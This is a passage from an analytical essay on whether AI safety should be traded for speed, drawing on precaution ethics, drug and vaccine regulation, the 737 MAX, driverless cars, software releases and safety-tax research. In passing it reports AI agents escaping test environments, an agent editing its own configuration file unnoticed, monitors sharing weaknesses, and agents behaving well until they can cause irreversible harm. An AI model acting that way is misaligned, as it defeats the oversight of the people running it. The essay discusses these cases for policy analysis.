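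*Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, adds that new technologies have typically removed worse risks than they created, and mentions air bags, blood transfusions and MRI scans. Hansson recounts that laboratory crash tests failed to prevent many injuries from inflating air bags, most of them minor, but that engineers later made these injuries much rarer by studying real accidents. Engineers could not learn from an extinction in this way because nobody would be left to study it, and for the same reason the history of past technologies could not include one.

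Uncertainty can also count equally against deploying AI and delaying it. Deployment might cause a catastrophe, but delay might leave humanity without the means to stop a pandemic. Hopster replies that precaution applies only to realistic threats, a point on which he finds scholars agree, and only when cost–benefit analysis can't give an answer. This rules out far-fetched dangers, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worry that slow progress prolongs exposure to existing dangers is realistic. Choosing between deployment and delay therefore requires evidence about the dangers of each. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, and engineered diseases are also a real threat. Faster AI development might make such diseases less dangerous, but this is much less clear than that it would make AI more dangerous.

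Philosophers also disagree about whether a single principle can work. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses Martin Peterson's mathematical argument that a suitably precise precautionary principle is incoherent. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. If that is right, AI developers may need rules for particular dangers more than a general principle.

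### Legitimacy

A company that releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on many people who have no say in its decisions, and it profits from going faster. If the amount of risk a society bears is a political matter, the company has no authority to decide it alone, even if it estimates the danger correctly. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) also treats precaution as political.

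This argument is about who should decide, so it doesn't guarantee that whoever decides will choose safety. An elected government could prefer speed, and Trump has a mandate to speak for American voters that Amodei lacks. A cautious company also decides for others when it withholds a useful system.

A defender can reply that when a company withholds its system, others are still free to build one, while people often can't opt out of the risks of a release. Elections also have limits, since American voters can't consent on behalf of foreigners or future generations, and most democracies restrict what a majority may do to a minority.

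Companies choose levels of risk all the time, as when a car maker designs its brakes, but they do so under safety laws and liability rules that the public can change. A voluntary agreement among companies gives the public much less control. Under the legitimacy argument, safety is therefore non-negotiable for the company but negotiable for the public. A company could be wrong to trade safety for speed on its own authority even if the public would have made the same trade.

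### A tiny gain in safety at an enormous price

Strict lexical priority goes further than any of these arguments can support, because it forbids even the smallest loss of safety. Suppose a finished AI system would prevent a million deaths a year, and one more year of testing would reduce the chance that it causes human extinction by one in a trillion. A developer who ranks safety lexically above every other good would have to wait, even though the extra testing would save 0.008 lives in expectation (given eight billion people alive) and a million people would die during the delay.

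Counting future generations doesn't strengthen the case for extra testing. In the earlier example of a billion-year future, a year's delay would lose a thousand times as much as the testing would save.

A defender might say that deaths during a delay are also failures of safety. But then both options involve failures of safety, and the developer has to weigh them against each other.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) shows that lexical theories have a general problem with harms that are possible but not certain. If only certain harms count, the theory almost never applies. If every chance of harm counts, the theory becomes absurdly demanding. If chances count only above a cut-off, two actions may each be permissible although doing both is not. For example, with a cut-off of 0.1 percent, two releases with independent risks of 0.06 percent each would pass separately,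 but together they carry a risk of almost 0.12 percent.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance about risk. Philosophers have proposed repairing such theories by ignoring chances below some tiny level. That would allow the developer to release the system, but the rule would then work much like a threshold.

### Why a threshold survives

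With a limit of one in a million, the developer could release the system once its risk fell below that level, without having to reduce the risk by a further one in a trillion. A system with a one in a thousand risk would have to wait even if it offered huge benefits. Most people already accept something similar for driving. *Risk Ethics* contrasts a one in ten chance of hitting a pedestrian, which seems unacceptable, with a one in a billion chance, which seems fine.

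But a limit of one in a million rather than one in a thousand needs a justification. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any probability limit was credible for a theory on which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Hansson thinks a line between reasonable and unreasonable risks will probably have to depend on factors such as the size of the benefits. If so, setting the limit involves a trade-off, and a society with more to gain from AI could reasonably choose a higher one.

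A safety rule can be based on a trade-off without being open to exceptions afterward. Legislators weigh deaths against inconvenience when they set an alcohol limit for drivers, but a driver over the limit can't excuse himself by saying that his trip is important. A fixed limit is especially useful for AI because the developer often estimates both the risks and the benefits, profits from release, and may be racing competitors. If it can reconsider the limit for every model, it will often find a reason to proceed.

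Huemer's problem with pairs of actions means the limit must cover total risk. A hundred releases with independent risks of 0.05 percent each would each meet a 0.1 percent limit, but their total risk would be about 5 percent. The length of the period also matters, because a 1 percent monthly cap, the AI Futures Project's example, would allow a risk of about 11 percent in a year and 45 percent in five years if companies used all of it.

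A precise limit also gives odd results for risks close to it. With a limit of 0.1 percent, a cure for cancer with a 0.101 percent risk of catastrophe would have to wait, while a trivial product with a 0.099 percent risk would meet the limit. The trivial product should still be rejected, because its benefits must also outweigh its remaining risks. Delaying the cure is a drawback of having a rule, and if such cases were common, the limit would probably be too low.

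Sometimes both releasing a new technology and delaying it may exceed the risk limit, for example if a war or pandemic would probably destroy humanity without it. The sensible choice is then whichever has the lower risk of catastrophe. This rule allows a decision without letting ordinary commercial benefits determine it.

Nobody can currently measure a one in a million chance of AI catastrophe, but engineers often protect against dangers whose probability they don't know. Hansson explains that they commonly build bridges to withstand two or three times the greatest expected load. Food regulators have traditionally limited human exposure to a hundredth of the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. A regulator could similarly require an AI system to stay well below a dangerous level of ability instead of just below it.

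Adding safeguards helps less if they can fail together. Three safety valves that each fail one time in a thousand would all fail together only one time in a billion if their failures were independent, but a single fire could destroy all three. Similarly, two AI monitors built from the same model could share a weakness.

### Systems that change after testing

A test before release may also become outdated if the system keeps changing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents, which keep producing new outputs, such as ideas or behaviours, without a fixed goal. By their definition, an observer who stops learning from what such an agent does will always find some later outputs harder to predict than earlier ones.

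They express the problem as a threshold. Let *R*ₜ be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from a future output, and let *ε* be the acceptable limit. A safety test gives false reassurance if *R*ₜ ≤ *ε* for an output soon after the test but *R*ₜ > *ε* for a later one. They cite a report that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. The user reportedly noticed the change in the agent's behaviour only two weeks later. Developers of such systems would therefore have to keep testing them during use.

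Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. "Speed" here means how quickly a system produces new outputs, not how soon a company releases it. Like Amodei, they can accept that a trade-off exists and still put safety first.

But the paper doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a system produces 100 new outputs a day and reviewers can check only 60. Halving the output would let them check everything, and making the outputs more alike might too. Hiring more reviewers would also improve safety, without reducing speed or novelty. The triangle therefore describes a system whose developers have already made the best use of their oversight.

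The paper's main example has the same weakness. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had over 300,000 users and more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry. This suggests that growth outpaced safeguards, but it doesn't show that better screening would have slowed growth much.

Sheth and colleagues are inconsistent about how much safety should constrain development. They say developers must address the risks before further development, but later deny that development should face broad constraints. They are more moderate about particular uses, accepting weaker safety guarantees for art and games than for science and robotics, where failures could be severe or irreversible. This amounts to a threshold that depends on the stakes, although they don't say how to set *ε*.

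### A defensible meaning of "non-negotiable"

A defensible rule would apply only to systems that could cause catastrophic harm beyond repair. For those systems, it would say:

- A public body sets a limit on the total risk of such harm over a stated period, before any developer asks to release a particular model.
- The developer must convince independent assessors that its system is within the limit, with a margin for what nobody can measure, and must do so again if the system changes in use.
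- Revenue and prestige never excuse exceeding the limit. A lead over rivals matters only if losing it would itself increase the risk of catastrophe.
- If every option exceeds the limit, the public body chooses the one with the lowest risk of catastrophe.
- Within the limit, people may weigh the remaining risks against speed and other benefits.

This rule would not apply to most AI products, and the public could revise the limit as evidence improved. Someone who expects to die soon without advanced AI might reasonably want a much higher limit. None of the four arguments shows that he is wrong to take a large risk with his own life, but under the consent and legitimacy arguments he has no right to impose that risk on everyone else.

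## What medicines, vaccines, aircraft, driverless cars and software show

A limit on risk works only if developers gather evidence before release, which takes time. Drug regulators, aircraft makers and software teams have all tried to cut that time in two ways. They can run the same tests in a better order or with more staff, or they can decide with less evidence. Both bring the product out sooner, so an early release date doesn't show which one a company used.

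### What stricter drug approval cost

Around 1960, thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, were born with severe deformities after their mothers took the sedative thalidomide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept the drug off the American market under existing law, but the maker had given it to some doctors for experimental use. The alarm helped Congress pass much stricter rules in 1962. Previously, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a drug whose maker hadn't shown it to be safe. The new law removed that time limit, required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, and let the FDA regulate trials in people.

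Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not previously on the market) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, he fitted a model to the years before the law, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the years after it. Britain provided another check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

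Losing these drugs would have done little harm if most of them didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would abandon a useless drug within about four years, but sales of drugs introduced just before the law held up well over that period. He concluded that the loss of good drugs far outweighed the savings from avoiding bad ones. He estimated the net loss at about $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

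Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study, so his figure mainly measures the cost of requiring proof that drugs work. He also assumed that people learn from experience whether a medicine works, which is hard when many patients recover without treatment. Some of his own evidence favours the law. When he sorted drugs by the American Medical Association's published evaluations, 16 of 80 introduced in 1960–62 looked ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. He didn't accept this as proof of improvement, because a difference that large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, but it is hardly evidence that the law failed to screen out bad drugs.

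The fall in new drugs is much better established than its effect on patients. The harm caution can do is easy to miss because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed.

### Faster review, with more staff and a deadline

In 1992, Congress passed a law meant to speed up FDA drug reviews without lowering the agency's standards. Drug companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Since 1997, the deadlines have been six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. Because the law added both reviewers and time pressure, its results are hard to interpret.

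Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate that faster review saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the law that sped up review was responsible for every withdrawal of a drug submitted under it, and that those drugs helped nobody.

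The economists estimated the years saved indirectly, by converting money into health. They put the total economic gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, which matches the life-years at $100,000 each. That total includes $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies. Counting only the $7 billion to $20 billion that went to consumers would reduce the gain to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, still more than the estimated loss. The estimated loss is also incomplete, because it omits injuries from drugs that stayed on the market with stronger warnings.

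In a later summary, Philipson and Sun estimate the gain from faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The gain exceeds the cost throughout these ranges, but the margin could be as small as $1.4 billion.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline turned out to be more dangerous than others. They counted a drug as having a safety problem if the FDA later gave it a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, or if it left the market. They first reported problems in 14 percent of near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the rest. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter published new figures of 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between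 FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA's records also had gaps.

That is about 13 near-deadline drugs with problems, compared with 11 other drugs. If near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the others, about four would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs. A few classification errors could change it considerably.

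The FDA rejected both the data and the conclusion. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). Another official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, only 28 percent were approved then, so the two sides apparently classified the drugs differently.

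In a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more trouble among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggest that reviewers who are short of time spend less on the last stage, when they discuss how to warn doctors and manage known risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected the data and allowed for other plausible influences. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, so the agency was partly defending its own record, but Carpenter's team was also defending its own work.

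Deadlines that no law imposed provide better evidence that haste matters. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), writing for the Cato Institute, studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19 percent came in December, compared with 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved just before the end of a year or month, or before a major holiday, later had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The pattern was worse in Decembers when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year. It remained after the researchers accounted for disease, market size and priority status, and December drugs didn't appear to be harder to review.

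Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They don't claim that faster approval is bad overall, because they couldn't measure how many patients the drugs helped. But even if regulators are usually too cautious, it makes little sense for them to be less cautious only in December. The researchers propose spreading approvals more evenly or re-examining drugs approved in the busiest weeks.

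These studies are more compatible than the dispute over them suggests. Philipson and colleagues evaluated the whole reform, while Carpenter and Cohen examined decisions made in a hurry. Suppose the reform cuts a review from 20 months to 10, with eight months saved by adding staff and two by skipping the final discussion of warnings. The reform could easily save lives overall, but a 12-month review that kept this discussion might save more.

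The FDA sometimes openly accepts less evidence through "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while it runs further trials. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* follows 52 cancer drugs that entered the market this way between 2011 and 2020. By the end of the study, 33 had full approval, 11 had left the market and 8 were still waiting. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of the 52, usually by adding a new warning, but only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

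Regulators also often learn about a treatment's risks after ordinary approval. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, about a third of new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action. The counts are based on different definitions, and cancer drugs are often toxic, so the difference between the counts doesn't measure the harm from faster approval.

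### Vaccines and the difference between overlapping tests and omitting them

COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of speeding up work by reorganising it. In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to have safe and effective vaccines available by January 2021. The FDA authorised two for emergency use that December, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, examined how six companies had saved time and concluded that development generally followed traditional practice, with some adaptations.

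Those adaptations differed in who took the extra risk.

| What companies did | Kind of change | Who took the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Began large-scale manufacturing during trials | Overlap | Taxpayers and investors |
| Combined phases of human trials or ran them together | Overlap | Trial volunteers |
| Ran some animal studies at the same time as human trials | Overlap | Trial volunteers |
| Used data from other vaccines built with the same technology | Borrowed evidence | Trial volunteers |
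| Sought authorisation after about two months of safety monitoring | Shorter follow-up | People vaccinated early |
| Tested safety in a small group before starting large trials | Step kept | Nobody |

Overlapping two steps is harmless if nobody needs the result of the first before starting the second. A factory can make vaccine doses before a trial ends, because the company can throw them away if the vaccine fails. But if human trials start before an animal study ends, a bad result might arrive after volunteers have had the injection. So an overlap can preserve all the evidence for the final decision and still expose some people to possible harm earlier. Similarly, the tests an AI developer runs during training protect against dangers in development only if somebody would stop training when the results were bad.

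Government funding made it possible to start manufacturing vaccines before trials ended, which was the safest way to overlap stages. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccine development, manufacturing and distribution. Two companies told GAO that they normally work through the stages one at a time, partly to limit financial risk. Much of the usual delay therefore protects the company's budget rather than patients. If an early production run costs $500 million and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, starting the run before the trial ends wastes $250 million on average, which is a small amount to spend in a pandemic to get a vaccine several months sooner.

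The companies still ran large trials before authorisation. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, and both vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases. GAO found that the four trial plans it reviewed covered mostly healthy adults and excluded groups such as children and pregnant women, so the trials provided much less evidence about those groups.

Even a trial of 44,000 people is too small to reliably reveal a very rare harm. By March 2022, US monitors had confirmed 60 cases of a dangerous clotting disorder after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, or about three per million doses. Nine were fatal. At that rate, a trial that gives the vaccine to 22,000 people has only about a 7 percent chance of including a case. One did occur in the company's trial, but investigators couldn't tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible. The company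 would have had to vaccinate almost a million volunteers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

Inflammation of the heart muscle after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was more common, at about 41 reported cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, but doctors also recognised this pattern only after vaccination had begun. Waiting a few more months would have revealed little about either harm unless many more people had been vaccinated. Gans has this kind of learning in mind when he objects to a pause. It worked because monitoring was good and regulators acted on what they saw. In April 2021, US authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six clotting cases in nearly seven million doses, then resumed its use ten days later with a warning.

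*Peltzman Revisited*, an economic analysis of recent drug regulation, calls the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval unprecedented. That seems right, but it is one success under unusual conditions. Infection was so widespread that the trials quickly produced enough cases to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated participants. Researchers already knew which protein to target, and governments were willing to pay heavily to save a month. Even so, money couldn't remove every delay. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses towards a goal of 300 million, and one manufacturer was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

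### Borrowed evidence and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also saved time by relying on evidence about an older product, but it did not properly test an important change. In 2011, when Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines altered how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

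In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the US House transport committee reported that pressure to compete with Airbus, keep to the schedule and limit costs had influenced decisions about the aircraft. Airlines wanted pilots to move from the old 737 to the new one without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if it became necessary. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It left the software out of the pilots' manual and later made MCAS much more powerful without ensuring that every relevant official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

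Boeing had some of the missing evidence. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots and then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The US grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. Its eventual fix made MCAS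 compare readings from two sensors that the plane already had.

This speed came from relying on less evidence, and it ended up losing far more time than it saved. But this is only one failure, which investigators reconstructed knowing how it ended. Other companies also have schedules and rivals, and most of their planes don't crash for this reason, so we can't infer from this case how often pressure leads to disaster. An expert committee that advised the US transport secretary also disagreed with part of the criticism, concluding in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

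Vaccine makers used data from related products to start sooner but still tested each new vaccine on tens of thousands of people, whereas Boeing used the 737's long record to avoid close scrutiny of the part that had changed. An AI developer that treats a new model as a small update to one it has already tested could make the same mistake as Boeing.

### Driverless cars and how good is good enough

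Driverless cars are the most direct test of whether to deploy a useful but imperfect technology early. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars on the roads when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early deployment saved lives over the long term in every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands.

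A simplified example with invented numbers shows where most of that advantage comes from. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of all driving as soon as the government allows them. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 75 percent safer would save 3,000. If the cars go into use now at 10 percent safer and reach 75 percent after five years of practice on the roads, they will save 17,000 lives over ten years.

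Waiting loses 2,000 of those lives if private testing can make the cars equally good in five years, and all 17,000 if it takes ten. The case for early release therefore depends much more on how much the cars improve through public use than on the small initial gain. It also depends on the cars being at least slightly safer than human drivers at the start, and on the public and regulators letting them stay on the road after a crash.

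Cruise, which General Motors owned, shows how that can fail. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise initially didn't tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended its permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

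The crash alone probably didn't destroy Cruise. In a report the company commissioned, a law firm blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and staff mistakes in handling the crash. Cruise was also losing a great deal of money, so nobody can say whether it would have survived with better safety. But Kalra and Groves's argument depends on early cars staying in use long enough to improve, and Cruise lost that chance through its handling of one injury.

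Waymo expanded much more gradually. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the general public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

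Waymo employees carried out the study, though they used crash reports that the company must file with the government. Comparing those reports with police records of human drivers' crashes also requires an adjustment for minor crashes that nobody reports. That adjustment alone is unlikely to explain the large differences, especially for serious injuries, which people usually report.

The study can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the distance Waymo covered. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Until they have driven that far, people have to use less serious crashes to judge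 the risk of fatal ones.

On roads, minor crashes are a fairly good guide to the risk of serious ones because both often have the same causes. Waymo's record also supports staged release, because its early service exposed few people to risk while the company gathered the evidence that later justified expansion. The record doesn't prove that slow expansion caused the good results, since Waymo also had more money and perhaps better technology than Cruise.

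### Why software teams can be both fast and reliable

Software companies provide the strongest statistical evidence that speed and reliability can go together. DORA, a research programme that Google now runs, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. It asks how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often it causes a failure and how quickly the team recovers. In its 2019 report, the best group released changes 208 times as often as the worst, and its changes were a seventh as likely to fail.

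Small releases explain much of this. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing a fault. If it releases them all at once, the release has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one fault, and engineers have to search 100 changes to find it. If it releases ten at a time, each release has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault, and engineers have to search only ten changes. The expected total number of faults is the same, but each one is easier to find and remove. Automatic tests also help, because they let a team check every change without waiting for a person.

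The surveys show that speed and reliability occur together, but not that releasing faster makes software more reliable. Skilled, well-funded teams may be better at both. The answers also come from people describing their own work. The pattern didn't hold throughout DORA's 2024 survey, where the second-fastest group reported about twice as many failed changes as the slower group below it.

AI-assisted coding has made the relationship weaker. In the 2024 survey, a 25 percent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 1.5 percent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, which leads to larger and riskier releases. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90 percent used AI at work. By then, more AI use was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability. DORA concluded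 that AI tends to amplify a team's existing strengths and weaknesses.

So writing code faster can reproduce the older result only if testing and review speed up as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attach the same condition to their argument that faster growth can reduce risk.

Frequent release also depends on being able to undo a mistake. For most software, a team can restore the previous version in minutes. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the about 8.5 million Windows computers that had already crashed. Many needed repairs by hand, and airlines and hospitals were disrupted for days. Sending the update to a small group first would have exposed the fault while crashing far fewer computers.

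### When there may be no second attempt

These industries differ both in how they gained speed and in what they could do after a failure.

| Case | Main source of speed | How soon harm became visible | How far harm could spread | What people could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster drug review | More reviewers, and sometimes hurried decisions | Often after years | People who took the drug | Sales, but not injuries |
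| COVID-19 vaccines | Overlapping steps, plus shorter follow-up | Weeks or months into mass use | People who had the vaccine | Further use, but not injuries |
| 737 MAX | Too little evidence about a new system | At the first crash | People on or near the aircraft | Further flights, but not deaths |
| Early driverless cars | Use before near-perfection | Usually at once | People on nearby roads | Software and permits, but not injuries |
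| Frequent software releases | Small changes and automatic tests | Often within minutes | Usually one service, sometimes millions of machines | Usually almost everything |

In all these fields, people could investigate a failure and try again, and later successes could make up for the loss. Averages are a good guide only under that condition, as the ruin argument shows. Philipson's estimates are therefore relevant to an AI tool that reads X-rays, but they provide almost no support for taking a 1 percent risk of extinction.

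A good safety record is also less informative when the worst outcome is rare. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 14 percent per release. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 consecutive releases without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stayed the same each time. Cars can accumulate enough miles for this kind of proof, but AI companies release far fewer major models, and each one is different from the last.

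For the most dangerous AI systems, the way vaccine makers organised their work is a better guide than their results. Governments can pay for tests and safeguards before knowing whether they will be needed, and developers can run tests at the same time as long as the results arrive before any decision that depends on them. Small releases and close monitoring work well for software and driverless cars, but they help only with dangers that first appear in a mild form. They may catch an AI agent that sometimes exceeds its instructions, but not one that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do irreversible harm.

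Warnings also have to lead to action. After the first MAX crash killed 189 people, the FAA had a forecast of more deaths but let the planes keep flying. US health authorities paused a vaccine after six cases, although the link was still uncertain and many people urgently wanted the vaccine. To act as quickly, an AI regulator would have to decide before release which results should stop a deployment, while the developer's revenue and schedule were not yet at stake.

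## What safety work has cost AI developers in performance and time

A safety measure can make an AI model less capable, more expensive to build and run, or later to reach customers. Researchers can measure the loss of capability by comparing copies of a model trained with and without the safety measure. They can't measure delay this way because a company releases each model only once, so most of the evidence about delay comes from what developers say about their own releases and pauses.

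### Reasoning lost to safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied three "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. All three had started as the same ordinary model. The researchers trained each one on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable replies, then measured how well it answered hard maths and science questions and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

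They tried two kinds of training example. In one, the model thinks briefly in fixed wording and then refuses. In the other, it reasons at length before replying. The table gives the results for their main model.

| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on long, reasoned replies | 56.3% | 30.8% |
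| After further training on short refusals instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. On a maths contest, it went from solving 12 of 30 problems to solving 4. Training on the reasoned replies lowered reasoning scores by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of harmful requests. Some of this safety training only repaired earlier damage, since reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

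The other two models lost different amounts of performance. On a test of PhD-level science, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost one point after training on the reasoned replies, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written those replies, so they resembled its usual style. The third model lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

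The safety training was simple and took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. It included no reasoning problems to preserve the models' reasoning ability, and a model trained only on short reasoning may learn to reason briefly about everything. The measure of harm is also crude, since one of the "harmful" questions asks for a Spanish swear word. The 31-point loss therefore shows how much careless safety training can reduce performance, but a careful developer might lose much less.

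Later researchers have tried to reduce this loss of performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in a model's reasoning score caused by safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. For the short refusals above, the score fell from 63.4 to 32.5, a tax of 30.9 points. To improve safety without any loss of general ability, the SAVeR² method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for replies that meet checkable standards.

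*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, such as freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that training examples with shorter reasoning give a better tradeoff between safety and ability. Huang's short refusals reduced ability the most, so brevity alone doesn't make an example good.

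These methods seem to improve the trade-off between safety and performance, but it is unclear whether any of them removes the safety tax entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods reduced the tax but still left a slight loss. The survey also defines the tax as an inevitable loss, which assumes what the experiments are meant to test. The SAVeR² definition allows a tax of zero, but it counts only losses in reasoning. A model could keep its full reasoning score and still annoy customers by refusing harmless requests, or take much longer to train.

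### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also stop a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might be relevant to weapons. They filtered documents on the subject out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch on the same amount of text as an unfiltered model.

Running the filter took only 0.83 percent as much computation as training the main model, because most documents never reached its slower second stage. A simple program first looks for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and lets through the roughly 92 percent of documents that it doesn't flag. A small language model then checks the rest to determine which to remove. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document that the program flags, about 8 percent of the total.

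O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On one test of the biology that the filter was meant to keep out, the filtered models did no better than chance. Somebody who has a copy of a model can usually undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on relevant scientific text. This resistance is especially useful for models that anyone may download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

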